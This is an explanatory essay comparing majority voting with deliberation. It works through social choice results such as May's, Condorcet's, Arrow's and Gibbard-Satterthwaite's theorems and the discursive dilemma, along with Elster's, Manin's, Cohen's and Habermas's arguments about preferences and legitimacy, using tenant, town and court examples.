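# The limits of voting: counting preferences and revising them through reasoned exchange

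## Adding up preferences and discussing them

Voting and deliberation are two ways for a group to reach a decision. In a vote, each member states a preference and a fixed rule turns these preferences into a result. In deliberation, members discuss the options and give one another reasons, and some may change their preferences. Most democratic bodies use both. Deliberative democrats are political theorists who hold that a democratic decision needs reasoned discussion among the people it binds. They object that voting on its own only registers whatever preferences people bring to it.

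Suppose that a tenants' association with eleven members has money for one repair this year, either the boiler or the roof. The chair calls for a show of hands as soon as the meeting opens. Six tenants vote for the boiler and five for the roof, so the association buys a boiler. Suppose instead that the tenants talk for an hour before they vote. A tenant on the top floor describes the water coming through her ceiling. Another, who has read the engineer's report, points out that the boiler should last three more winters, and three of the boiler's supporters change their minds. The treasurer explains how much the old boiler adds to the pensioners' bills, and one supporter of the roof switches to the boiler. The roof then wins by seven votes to four.

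The chair counted hands in the same way on both evenings, but the preferences had changed by the second. The second decision is not necessarily better, because the engineer could be wrong, or the tenants could have followed whoever talked most.

### The basic terms

The terms for counting preferences come from social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones. A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst. A profile lists every group member's preference ordering or vote. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective decision or ranking.

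Majority rule is the best-known aggregation rule. As a function, it counts each vote for the boiler as 1 and each vote for the roof as −1, and adds them up. A positive sum means the boiler wins, a negative sum means the roof wins, and zero is a tie. The sum is 6 − 5 = 1 on the first evening and 4 − 7 = −3 on the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever instructions people follow to get from one to the other, so the possible rules can be counted. Three voters choosing between two options without abstentions can produce eight profiles. Each profile can lead to either option or to a tie, so a committee of three has 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Most are absurd, and much of social choice theory consists of finding conditions that exclude the absurd ones.

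Definitions of deliberation vary more. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) uses a working definition that suits comparison with voting. It defines deliberation as a procedure for communicating, typically before a collective decision, that is designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion. Discussion is substantive when it deals with the options and the reasons for and against them, which can include people's stories about their own experience. It is balanced when it includes different perspectives and arguments, and civil when the participants treat one another with respect.

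This is a fairly modest definition. Some theorists reserve the word for something close to what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called an ideal speech situation, in which nobody's power over anybody else affects the exchange. Few real meetings would qualify. List also distinguishes the procedure from how people behave in it. A chair can give every tenant equal time and hand round a fair summary of the engineer's report, and the tenants may still not listen. The definition doesn't require agreement either, so whether the tenants reach it has to be found out.

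Formally, an aggregation rule takes a profile, which consists of one preference ordering for each person, and returns one decision for the group. In one of the simple models that List reviews, deliberation instead returns another profile. Eleven tenants who discuss a question still have eleven preference orderings afterwards, and unless these coincide, the group still has to decide.

### Three models of a decision

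A group can use either operation alone or both together, which gives three models of how it decides. In what List calls the pure aggregative model, an aggregation rule turns votes directly into a decision, as on the tenants' first evening. In the pure deliberative model, people discuss the question until they agree or settle on a compromise, and nobody needs to vote. In the mixed model, people discuss and then vote, as the tenants did on the second evening.

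The pure deliberative model has had defenders, and the political theorist Jon Elster gave a much-quoted summary of their hope that rational discussion would make preferences unanimous. List thinks the model is unrealistic. Very few organizations decide by consensus alone, and the Quakers are cited so often partly because there are few other examples. For most purposes, then, the choice is between voting immediately and voting after discussion. People who favour the second, mixed model still need to know what makes an aggregation rule good.

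### Two defences of majority rule

One defence of majority rule appeals to fairness and does not depend on the quality of the results. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, however the votes fall.
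- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. If two tenants trade votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike. If every supporter of the boiler switches to the roof and every supporter of the roof switches to the boiler, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option, and if the votes have produced a tie, one change of vote breaks it in the direction of the change.

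These conditions leave only majority rule. Hansen (2009), explaining May's result, writes each person's position as 1, 0 or −1, where 0 means indifference. If a profile has equally many 1s and −1s, neutrality means that reversing every vote must reverse the result. But the reversed profile still has equally many votes on each side, only from different people, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. Only a tie equals its own reverse, so the result must be a tie. If one of the indifferent voters then sides with the boiler, the boiler wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as more votes join it. Whichever option has more votes therefore wins.

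The theorem also makes it possible to describe other rules by the conditions they break. Giving some members more votes than others breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds of a jury for a conviction, with acquittal as the default, breaks neutrality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presumption of innocence may justify this. If neither option can win without two thirds, the rule breaks positive responsiveness, because a single vote may not be enough to end a deadlock.

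All four conditions of May's theorem concern how votes are turned into a result. A six-to-five vote by tenants who have never seen the engineer's report satisfies them as fully as a seven-to-four vote by tenants who have discussed it for an hour. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for counting votes by majority, but it doesn't show whether to count them before or after discussion.

The other defence is that majorities tend to be right. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies where one of two answers is correct, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. The theorem also assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right and that voters choose independently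 of one another. Owen, Grofman and Feld explain that, under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as voters are added if p is above one half, and falls towards zero if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, adding voters does not change it.

Suppose the tenants are voting on whether the boiler will survive the winter, and each has a 60% chance of being right. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), a total of 64.8%. For eleven voters, the same calculation includes every case in which at least six are right, and the total is 75.3%. With 101 voters it is about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each tenant has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they have all heard the same false rumour about the boiler, the majority of eleven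 is right 24.7% of the time, and the group would do better to let one member decide.

The rumour would damage both assumptions, since voters who share a source are not independent. The theorem can still hold with some dependence between voters, but how much it tolerates varies with how their votes are linked. If all eleven tenants copy one neighbour, their majority is only as reliable as that neighbour. It is also hard to know when the theorem applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Franz Dietrich that nobody can have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at the same time, even if both are true.

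Independence is probably the assumption that matters most when comparing voting with discussion. List observes that deliberation may make individual voters more reliable but less independent. If an hour's discussion raises each tenant's chance of being right from 60% to 70%, and they still judge independently, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, up from 75%. But if the discussion works by persuading everyone to adopt the view of one tenant, who is right 70% of the time, the group is also right 70% of the time. It is then less reliable than before the discussion, even though each member is more reliable. Real discussions will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the theorem can't be used to predict where.

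### What goes wrong with three options

Both defences concern a choice between two options. Condorcet also discovered that majority rule can fail when there are three. Suppose three tenants rank the boiler (x), the roof (y) and a new lift (z) as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z by the same margin. A consistent group ranking would then place x above z, but voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. This is called a majority cycle. No option beats all the others, and majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking even though each tenant has one.

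In a cycle, the order of voting can decide the outcome. If the chair puts x against y first and then the winner against z, the tenants get the lift. If she starts with y against z, they get the boiler, and if she starts with x against z, they get the roof. The chair could therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order, without any tenant changing a preference.

Three voters can form 216 profiles of strict rankings over three options, and only 12 produce a cycle. If every ranking were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew. Real preferences are not distributed so evenly, and List cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in practice, even without deliberation.

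The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority rule. He looked for a rule that would turn individual preference orderings into a collective ordering and meet five conditions. It should work for every possible combination of individual orderings. It should always produce a consistent ranking, with no cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group should too. The group's ranking of x against y should depend only on how individuals rank those two. And there should be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on each pair of options meets all of them except consistency, and other rules fail other conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow called the conditions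 value judgments and accepted that it is not always desirable for a rule to meet every one.

### Two literatures

Readers of Arrow have drawn different lessons from his theorem. In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued that results like Arrow's undermine any idea of democracy as government by the will of the people, since there may be no such will. The economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings alone carry too little information for good collective choices. Riker's reading has lost support over the years, but it made social choice theory seem discouraging to supporters of democracy.

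Deliberative theory grew up largely apart from this work. Scholars credit Joseph Bessette with coining the phrase "deliberative democracy" in 1980, and writers such as Joshua Cohen developed the idea over the following decade. They wrote about legitimacy, equality and reason-giving, mostly without theorems, and tended to be optimistic. Social choice theorists usually took preferences as given and said little about where they came from.

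A dialogue between social choice theory and deliberative democracy began in the 1990s. In *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992), Miller argued that deliberative democracy is less exposed than simple vote-counting to arbitrary rules and strategic voting, partly because discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked (so that the options can be lined up with everyone liking an option less the further it lies from their favourite). John Dryzek and Christian List went further in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They wrote that most people thought the two traditions were "at loggerheads", because social choice theory seemed to prove impossible the rational collective outcomes that deliberative democrats sought. They argued that the impossibility theorems identify the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results, and that deliberation can help to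 bring those conditions about. If they are right, Arrow's theorem is a reason to talk before voting, though the strength of that reason depends on how discussion affects people's preferences.

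## What a ballot records and what it leaves out

The six tenants who voted for the boiler on the first evening each count as one vote, regardless of how sure they are or how much they care. One of them thinks the boiler will fail before spring, but puts the chance at no more than 55%. She doesn't mind much because she owns an electric heater, and she would switch to the roof at once if she learned that the boiler had three winters left. The man beside her has a newborn baby, is certain that the boiler is failing, and would vote for it whatever the engineer wrote.

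The chair's count of hands doesn't show the voters' reasons, how strongly they feel, how confident they are, or what they would think if one of their beliefs proved false. Two people can even cast the same vote for conflicting reasons. One tenant may vote for the roof to save the building money on heating, and another because he hopes the old boiler will break down and force the association to buy a costlier system.

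Strength of feeling also matters to a third defence of majority rule, which List describes alongside the arguments from fairness and accuracy. If each voter gains one unit of welfare when the group chooses the option they prefer, and nothing otherwise, majority rule always produces the largest total welfare. This result, known as the Rae-Taylor theorem, holds only if everyone has the same stake in the decision. If the boiler is worth £50 to each of its six supporters, and leaving the roof alone will cost each of the other five tenants £200 in water damage, the six-to-five vote leaves the group £700 worse off.

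A ballot that leaves out how confident voters are can make a group less accurate. Say two tenants are each 55% sure that the boiler will fail this winter, while a third, a retired heating engineer, is 95% sure that it will last. If they vote, they will decide two to one that it will fail. But suppose they have independent evidence, start from even odds and are as reliable as they think they are. The first two opinions together then give odds of about 1.5 to 1 that the boiler will fail, and the third gives odds of 19 to 1 that it will last. Combining all three gives the boiler about a 93% chance of lasting.

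### Two towns with the same result

It is harder to count what voters would think if they were better informed. Two imaginary towns, Aldham and Burley, each have 1,000 voters and a proposal to build a power plant. Both vote for the plant by 600 to 400.

In Aldham, most people relied on a leaflet that put the plant's cost at £40 million. The printer had used an old estimate, and the real figure is £90 million. Of the plant's 600 supporters, 250 would oppose it at that price, so it would have lost by 650 to 350 if the leaflet had been correct. Burley's voters knew the real figure, and 600 of them still wanted the plant after they had questioned the engineers, compared it with buying power from elsewhere, and listened to the people who would live downwind of it.

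The vote counts are the same in both towns, so majority rule approves both plants, while a two-thirds requirement would reject both. Any other rule that treats voters alike and depends only on how many are on each side must also give the two towns the same result.

This is not obviously a fault in the rule. To distinguish Aldham from Burley, a rule would need information about how the voters had formed their opinions, and somebody would have to assess that information. Few people would want the returning officer to discount the votes of residents who had believed a leaflet. Both sides can check a count that uses only the marks on the paper, but such a count makes the result in Aldham look as well supported as the result in Burley. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to address it outside the count, for instance by correcting the leaflet before polling day or holding a second vote.

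### When voters misreport their preferences

So far we have assumed that people vote honestly. Voters may have a reason to lie when there are three options, but not when there are two and the majority wins, since voting for the option they like less can only help it to win.

Suppose the tenants can choose the boiler, the roof or a new lift, that each has one vote, and that a tie involving the roof goes to the roof. Five want the roof most, five want the boiler most, and the eleventh prefers the lift, then the boiler, then the roof. If she votes for the lift, the boiler and the roof tie and she gets the roof, her last choice. If she votes for the boiler, it wins by six to five. The minutes will then show six votes for the boiler, just as they would if six tenants liked it best.

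Strategic voting, as Gibbard (1973) defined it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, means securing an outcome you prefer by misrepresenting your preferences. People had long suspected that no voting system could rule it out, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is nearly true. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter, allow every possible ranking, involve no chance, and can produce at least three different winners. Under any such rule, some voter in some situation can do better by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

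The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise. The tenant who wanted the lift had to know how ten other people would vote, which is easier in a small association than in a national election. Even so, the result means that counting votes can't guarantee that the ballots reflect voters' true preferences.

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster questions the idea of basing decisions on given preferences, because nobody can observe preferences directly. People have to express them, and they will presumably choose what to express with a view to what it gets them. The preferences that are counted may therefore differ from the real ones, and Elster warns that everybody might actually prefer a different outcome from the one the count produces.

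The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, shows how this could happen. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose the eleventh tenant is away. Of the other ten, five rank the boiler first, the roof second and the lift last, and five rank the roof first, the boiler second and the lift last. If they all vote honestly, the boiler and the roof get 15 points each and the lift gets none. But each of the roof's supporters can take a point from the boiler by ranking it last, below the lift, and each of the boiler's supporters can do the same to the roof. If all ten do so, each option gets 10 points. The tenants then draw lots to break the tie, with a one-in-three chance of installing the lift, which they all consider the worst use of the money.

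Under some voting rules, voters can never gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Elster names two, and calls such systems "rather unattractive in other respects". One is dictatorship, since the dictator gets whatever he says he wants. The other draws a single ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A voter's ballot then matters only if it is drawn, and if drawn it decides the outcome, so voters have no reason to name anything but their true favourite. Under this rule Burley would have a 40% chance of rejecting a plant that 600 of its 1,000 voters want.

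### Ballots with more room

A single mark leaves out a lot, so an obvious remedy is to let people put more on the ballot. List describes this as one of the main ways social choice theorists have tried to avoid results like Arrow's theorem.

Asking voters to rank the options is the smallest step beyond a single vote. With three options, there are three possible single votes and six possible strict rankings, so the chair would also learn that the tenant who wants the lift prefers the boiler to the roof. But a ranking doesn't record how strongly voters feel. A voter who finds the first two options almost equally good can submit the same ranking as one who would move out if the second were chosen over the first.

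Scores can record how strongly voters prefer one outcome to another. Suppose Burley's voters rate both possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The 600 supporters only slightly prefer the plant, so they give it 6 and the alternative 4. The 400 opponents would have to live near it, so they give it 0 and the alternative 10. The alternative wins by 6,400 points to 3,600. The minority gets its way because it cares more, which on these figures is arguably right. But if the supporters anticipate this and also give 10 to the side they favour and 0 to the other, the plant wins by 6,000 to 4,000, and the scores contain no more information than the original vote. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's.

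Quadratic voting is designed to discourage exaggeration. Voters receive a budget of credits to spread over several decisions, and the credits they spend on each decision equal the square of the votes they cast on it, so one vote takes one credit, two take four, and three take nine. Each extra vote takes more credits than the one before, so people have a reason to stop when another vote on one decision is worth less to them than the same credits spent elsewhere. In the ideal case, they cast votes in proportion to how much they care. If Burley's 600 supporters spend 4 credits each and its 400 opponents spend 25 each, the plant gets 1,200 votes and the opposition gets 2,000.

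These schemes reduce the incentive to misreport but don't remove it. Gibbard derived his result from a more general theorem about game forms, his term for games whose rules fix how the players' actions lead to outcomes but not how much anyone likes those outcomes. It shows that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do. Giving scores and spending credits are also actions, so a voter facing three or more possible outcomes may still need to guess what everyone else will do.

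Suppose Aldham uses the same ballots. Supporters of the plant believe it costs £40 million, which makes it look like a bargain. They might spend 36 credits each, which would give them 3,600 votes to the opposition's 2,000, and the plant would win. The ballots would record their enthusiasm accurately, but that enthusiasm comes from the error in the leaflet, and quadratic voting would give each misinformed supporter six votes instead of the one they would have in a plain vote.

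Elster writes that many of his objections to social choice theory would remain even if someone solved the conceptual and technical problems of comparing how strongly people feel, because they concern the assumption that preferences are given. Richer ballots let voters submit rankings instead of marks, or numbers instead of rankings. The voting rule is still a function from those inputs to a result, and it includes no step in which voters reconsider their inputs. A second round of voting may give people an occasion to reconsider, but they do so between the counts.

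Aldham might avoid this problem with a ballot that let people vote for the plant on the condition that it costs less than £60 million. Once an auditor had established the price, the clerk could strike out every vote whose condition had failed, without asking anyone to vote again. But the people who wrote the ballot would have to guess in advance which belief would prove false, and the town would have to trust the auditor. A more ambitious version would collect votes on the reasons for a decision as well as on the decision.

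### Three judges and a contract

Counting votes on reasons creates its own difficulty, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges. In List's version, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he did a certain act and the contract prohibited it. The judges reach these conclusions.

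| | Did he do it? | Did the contract prohibit it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's reasoning is valid. Judge 1 accepts both premises and so finds the defendant liable. Judges 2 and 3 each reject one premise and so find him not liable. Yet two-to-one majorities hold that he did the act, that the contract prohibited it, and that he isn't liable. Anyone who held all three opinions would contradict the law that all three judges accept.

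The contradiction arises because the two majorities are made up of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 say he did it, and judges 1 and 3 say the contract prohibited it. Only judge 1 says both, so only a minority of the three accepts both claims.

The court could avoid contradicting itself in two ways. If it voted only on the conclusion, the defendant would win by two to one. If it voted only on the two premises and then applied the law to the results, he would lose. The same judges with the same opinions would reach opposite verdicts, depending on which questions the presiding judge put to the vote.

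Majority votes on the reasons for a decision can support a choice that every voter opposes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. Each premise would still pass by two to one, and voting on the premises would therefore commit them to buying the guard.

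The philosopher Philip Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons. He and Christian List showed that it isn't limited to majority rule. Their theorem concerns judgments in which people either accept or reject a proposition, without degrees of confidence. It assumes at least two people, who judge at least two separate propositions P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and the denial of that combined claim. Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts either a proposition or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). A rule for combining these judgments should meet three conditions. Universal domain and anonymity are the same as in May's theorem, but apply to these judgments instead of votes. Systematicity means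 that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of people accepting a proposition can matter, so if two propositions have equal support, the group must accept both or neither. In the judges' case, let P be "he did it" and Q be "the contract prohibited it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q", so the group must accept all three of these or none of them. If it accepts all three, its judgments are inconsistent, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it hasn't accepted the denial. But "P and Q" implies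 P, which it hasn't accepted, so its judgments aren't deductively closed. For a larger odd number of people, adding pairs with opposite views on every question keeps the three totals equal. With an even number, the group can split equally between "P and Q" and its denial, and must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

The argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or any other threshold. A group can avoid the problem only by giving something up. It can abandon anonymity and let one person settle the difficult cases, as company boards sometimes do for shareholders. It can abandon completeness and accept only what a very large majority supports. List and Pettit show that with three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. A court of three would then need unanimity, and these judges aren't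 unanimous on any question, so the court would have no verdict. Discussion might also bring people's judgments close enough together to avoid the problem, though relying on this means giving up on a rule that works however people disagree. Or the group can abandon systematicity and treat some propositions as premises that settle the rest.

### Voting on the premises

Pettit favours the last of these where a group can manage it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) argues that people who have to live with a group's decisions are protected against arbitrary power only if they can ask for the reasons behind a decision and challenge it if the reasons are bad or don't support it. They can do this only if the group can be held to the reasons it gives.

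If the plaintiff asks why the defendant isn't liable, a court that votes on conclusions can't answer as a court. A majority of its members think that the defendant did the act, and a majority think that the contract prohibited it, but pointing this out won't change the verdict. Pettit calls such a group "unconversable". If the court votes on premises instead, its verdict follows from its public findings, and an appeal can attack those findings one by one.

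Pettit thinks that having each member publish an opinion, as judges often do, would serve most groups poorly. Members come and go while the group continues, and many groups are too large for anyone to question each member. He adds that the result of a vote on the conclusion depends partly on how far the majorities behind the different premises happen to overlap, which isn't a reason for or against the conclusion. Voting on each premise may also make members more careful. When members vote only on the conclusion, someone who has rejected one premise already knows how to vote and can stop thinking about the others, and a prejudiced member can more easily hide the prejudice by giving only a yes or no.

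Pettit discusses a case where premise voting looks wrong. A court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, so premise voting denies the retrial, although two of the three judges think the law requires it. Pettit agrees that the appellant should probably get a retrial. He replies that the court could take the odd result as a sign that it should revise one of its findings, could treat "one or the other happened" as a single question, or could dismiss only the grounds that every judge rejects. These responses are sensible, but they concede a good deal. In each, the judges decide that the outcome is unacceptable and adjust the procedure to change it, so the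 premises no longer settle the matter on their own. Pettit's remaining claim is that a group should make its findings and decisions fit together, whichever of them it has to adjust.

Premise voting isn't clearly the more accurate method either. In an appendix, Pettit and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz compare the two methods under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, and present their results as only suggestive. Suppose that each of three judges has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise, and that all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. Voting on the premises gives the right verdict 80.7% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 80.9%. But a court can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance when it rightly clears a defendant but wrongly believes that he didn't do the act. If only verdicts that rest on correct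 findings count, premise voting succeeds 61% of the time, when a majority is right about each premise. Voting on the conclusion succeeds 49% of the time, when a majority of the judges are each right about both premises. Pettit thinks the second comparison is the relevant one, because deliberative democrats want groups to be right for good reasons, though a defendant might care more about the verdict.

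The method also depends on agreement about what the premises are. Courts can take them from legal doctrine, and a promotions committee may have written criteria. Most groups have neither, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Some people in Burley might first decide whether the town needs more power and then judge the plant, while others are sure the plant is wrong and infer that the town can do without the power. Pettit accepts that a whole electorate will rarely agree on a list of premises, and that the most anyone can ask of voters is that they reason well individually.

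List notes that voting on premises is still an aggregation rule, which a group can apply without discussion. If the council in Aldham had asked people to vote separately on whether the town needed the power and whether it could afford the plant, the same voters would have answered the second question with the same leaflet. A majority would probably have said that the town could afford it, and the council could have cited that result as its reason for building.

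## The deliberative case against deciding by majority alone

Aldham's voters were wrong about a price, and a corrected leaflet would have fixed that. Deliberative democrats have two further objections to deciding by majority alone, and both apply even when voters have the facts right. The first concerns where preferences come from, since people may want things for reasons that make their wants a poor basis for governing others. The second concerns legitimacy, meaning whether even a decision's opponents should accept it as binding, and here deliberative democrats hold that a majority owes reasons to the people it outvotes.

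A town could escape one complaint and still face the other. Suppose every voter in Burley spent a month at home studying the power plant, examined their own motives honestly, and then voted without discussing it with anyone. Their preferences would be about as sound as preferences get, but nobody would have told the people living downwind why they should put up with the smoke. In another town, the majority might explain its position at length, even though most of its members had picked it up from their parents.

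### Elster's argument about preferences

The best-known version of the first complaint is in Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986). He argues in five steps that people's real preferences, and not only the ones they choose to express, may be a weak foundation for a collective choice.

1. Social choice theory takes preferences as given and assumes that the available options don't influence them.
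2. In fact they sometimes do, and conformity, habit and spite also affect what people want.
3. When a preference has a defect of this kind, satisfying it doesn't justify the outcome.
4. Shoppers mostly choose for themselves, so their defective preferences are their own business. Voters choose for one another, so other people may object to decisions that rest on such preferences.
5. Politics has to produce justice as well as efficiency, and adding up the preferences people had before they entered politics is a poor way to do that.

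Elster illustrates the second step with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Under the theory, the fox would lose nothing if someone fenced off the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he had given up hope of reaching them, so using his preference to justify the fence is circular. The fox has an adaptive preference, one shaped by what a person believes they can get.

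Suppose a tenant on the fourth floor has bad knees. She asked the association for a lift for ten years, and it always refused. She now believes the stairs keep her fit, and she ranks the lift last. She is sincere and knows what each repair would cost. If the chair goes by the rankings, she will conclude that dropping the lift from the list does this tenant no harm, even though the association's refusals led the tenant to rank it last.

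Conversely, people can want something because they can't have it, as with forbidden fruit. Elster calls such preferences counter-adaptive. If the association built a lift for a man with this kind of preference, he would stop wanting it, and the lift would not give him the satisfaction that was supposed to justify the expense.

Adjusting one's wants to circumstances can be reasonable, as when a tenant moves to the ground floor and loses interest in the lift. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster distinguishes wants that adapt without the person noticing from wants that a person deliberately reshapes to fit what is possible, and he objects to the first kind. The distinction is hard for an observer to apply. The woman with bad knees would give the same ranking whether she had simply given up or had thought it over and decided to treat the stairs as exercise.

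Adaptive preferences are one kind of defective preference. A preference can fail on autonomy, which concerns how the person came to have it, or on morality, which concerns what it is a preference for. Elster admits that he can't give a positive definition of autonomy, and compares it to good judgment about facts. Some people can weigh a mass of scattered evidence without giving any one piece too much importance, and an autonomous person forms wants in a similarly undistorted way. The obstacles he lists include the urge to copy other people, the urge to differ from them, and attachment to whatever one has done before. Under morality he puts spite and sadism, and arguably the desire for goods that only a few people can have. For example, everybody can want twice the average income, but they can't all get it, and trying may leave everybody worse off.

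A preference can pass one test and fail the other. A tenant who votes to help the pensioners because all his friends are doing so has a decent preference but formed it badly. His neighbour might reflect for weeks and still vote against the boiler because she wants the family downstairs to be cold. Elster thinks we cannot rule out in advance that somebody could be both spiteful and autonomous.

### Why a voter isn't a customer

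Under the principle of consumer sovereignty, a customer's preferences are his own affair even when they are defective, as when he buys an ugly coat because all his friends have one. Elster accepts this principle to the extent that the customer chooses between options that differ only in how they affect him. Voters rarely face such options. When tenants vote against a lift, for example, they decide whether a neighbour with bad knees can easily leave her flat, so she has good reason to ask what their preference is based on.

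Elster concedes that counting given preferences can solve some collective problems. If people affected one another only by dumping rubbish in each other's backyards, voting might solve the problem, since everyone affected could vote. But it would not stop them from leaving the rubbish for later generations, who cannot vote on it.

The argument so far is only a criticism of preferences. A social choice theorist could agree with it and reply that the remedy would be worse. If the only alternative to counting preferences as they stand is to have someone censor them, people who want power will take over the censor's office. Elster mentions two ways to avoid this. People could "launder" their preferences by censoring themselves, as the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed, or they could change their preferences through public discussion, a view that Elster associates with Habermas and reconstructs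 in two steps.

One step concerns what a speaker can say in public. A tenant who asks the meeting to mend the roof only because it would benefit him is bargaining rather than arguing, so he has to appeal to the good of the building. The other step is psychological. Somebody who keeps invoking the common good may come to care about it, much as Blaise Pascal held that people who go through the motions of religious belief will end up believing.

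Elster largely agrees with this view but thinks it needs strengthening in several places. If people come to want what they have been arguing for only because the mismatch between their words and their wishes makes them uncomfortable, their new preference is no more autonomous than the fox's. The change has to come from the reasons themselves. Appeals to the common good may also fail to filter out self-interest. There are usually several ways to make everyone better off, and each gives some group an extra benefit. Members of that group can persuade themselves of a theory in which their favourite plan is the only one that works. Elster's example is the economic thinking behind the early Reagan administration, though he doesn't accuse its supporters of insincerity. A little discussion could even do harm if it led some people to vote for the common good while the rest went on voting for themselves.

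These doubts do not undermine the first four steps. Some preferences do deserve scrutiny before they bind other people. Whether discussion provides that scrutiny depends on how it affects participants, and Elster's chapter offers arguments about this but few observations.

### What a majority owes the people it outvotes

On the first evening, five tenants wanted the roof, and they must now help pay for a boiler. If they ask why, the other six can answer that there were more of them. The second complaint is that this answer is incomplete, though the people who make this complaint disagree about what else it needs.

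In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), the French political theorist Bernard Manin observed that many theorists trace legitimacy to the wills of individuals and treat those wills as already formed. On this view, only a unanimous decision is legitimate, because anyone in the minority has to obey against her will. Groups almost never agree unanimously, so theorists accept majority rule as a substitute, without really explaining how the will of the majority can count as the will of everyone.

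Manin rejected the assumption that people come to a political question with their wills already formed. They have incomplete information, and their wants are half-formed and partly in conflict, so a decision has no settled will to match. He based legitimacy on the process in which people make up their minds: a legitimate decision results from everyone's deliberation, even though it doesn't express everyone's will. The five tenants can accept the boiler if the six heard the case for the roof before they voted. Thirty years later, Manin still defended a version of this view. He argued that debating both sides of a decision treats the minority with respect, and proposed that societies organize debates separately from election campaigns so that the two sides respond to each other's arguments.

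Cohen (1989) proposes a stricter test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*. He describes an ideal procedure in which free and equal participants give reasons for what they propose and look for reasons that everyone can accept. An outcome is legitimate if and only if people in that position could have agreed to it. A decision can fail this test even after a long discussion. If the only reason anyone has offered for the boiler is that the people on the lower floors matter more, those on the top floor could not have agreed to it as equals, and more discussion would not help. Cohen accepts that even ideal deliberation may end in a majority vote, but he expects that people who have looked for reasons that would persuade everyone will vote differently from people who haven't.

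Habermas's version starts from his theory of communication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains that he distinguished reasoning aimed at mutual understanding from reasoning aimed only at success. In his political theory, a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. He treats a majority vote as a pause in that discussion. The losing side stops acting on its view for now, without admitting that it was wrong, and may still persuade the majority later. His case rests on more than respect, since *Political Communication in Media Society* (Habermas 2006) also examines the empirical evidence that political deliberation can track the truth.

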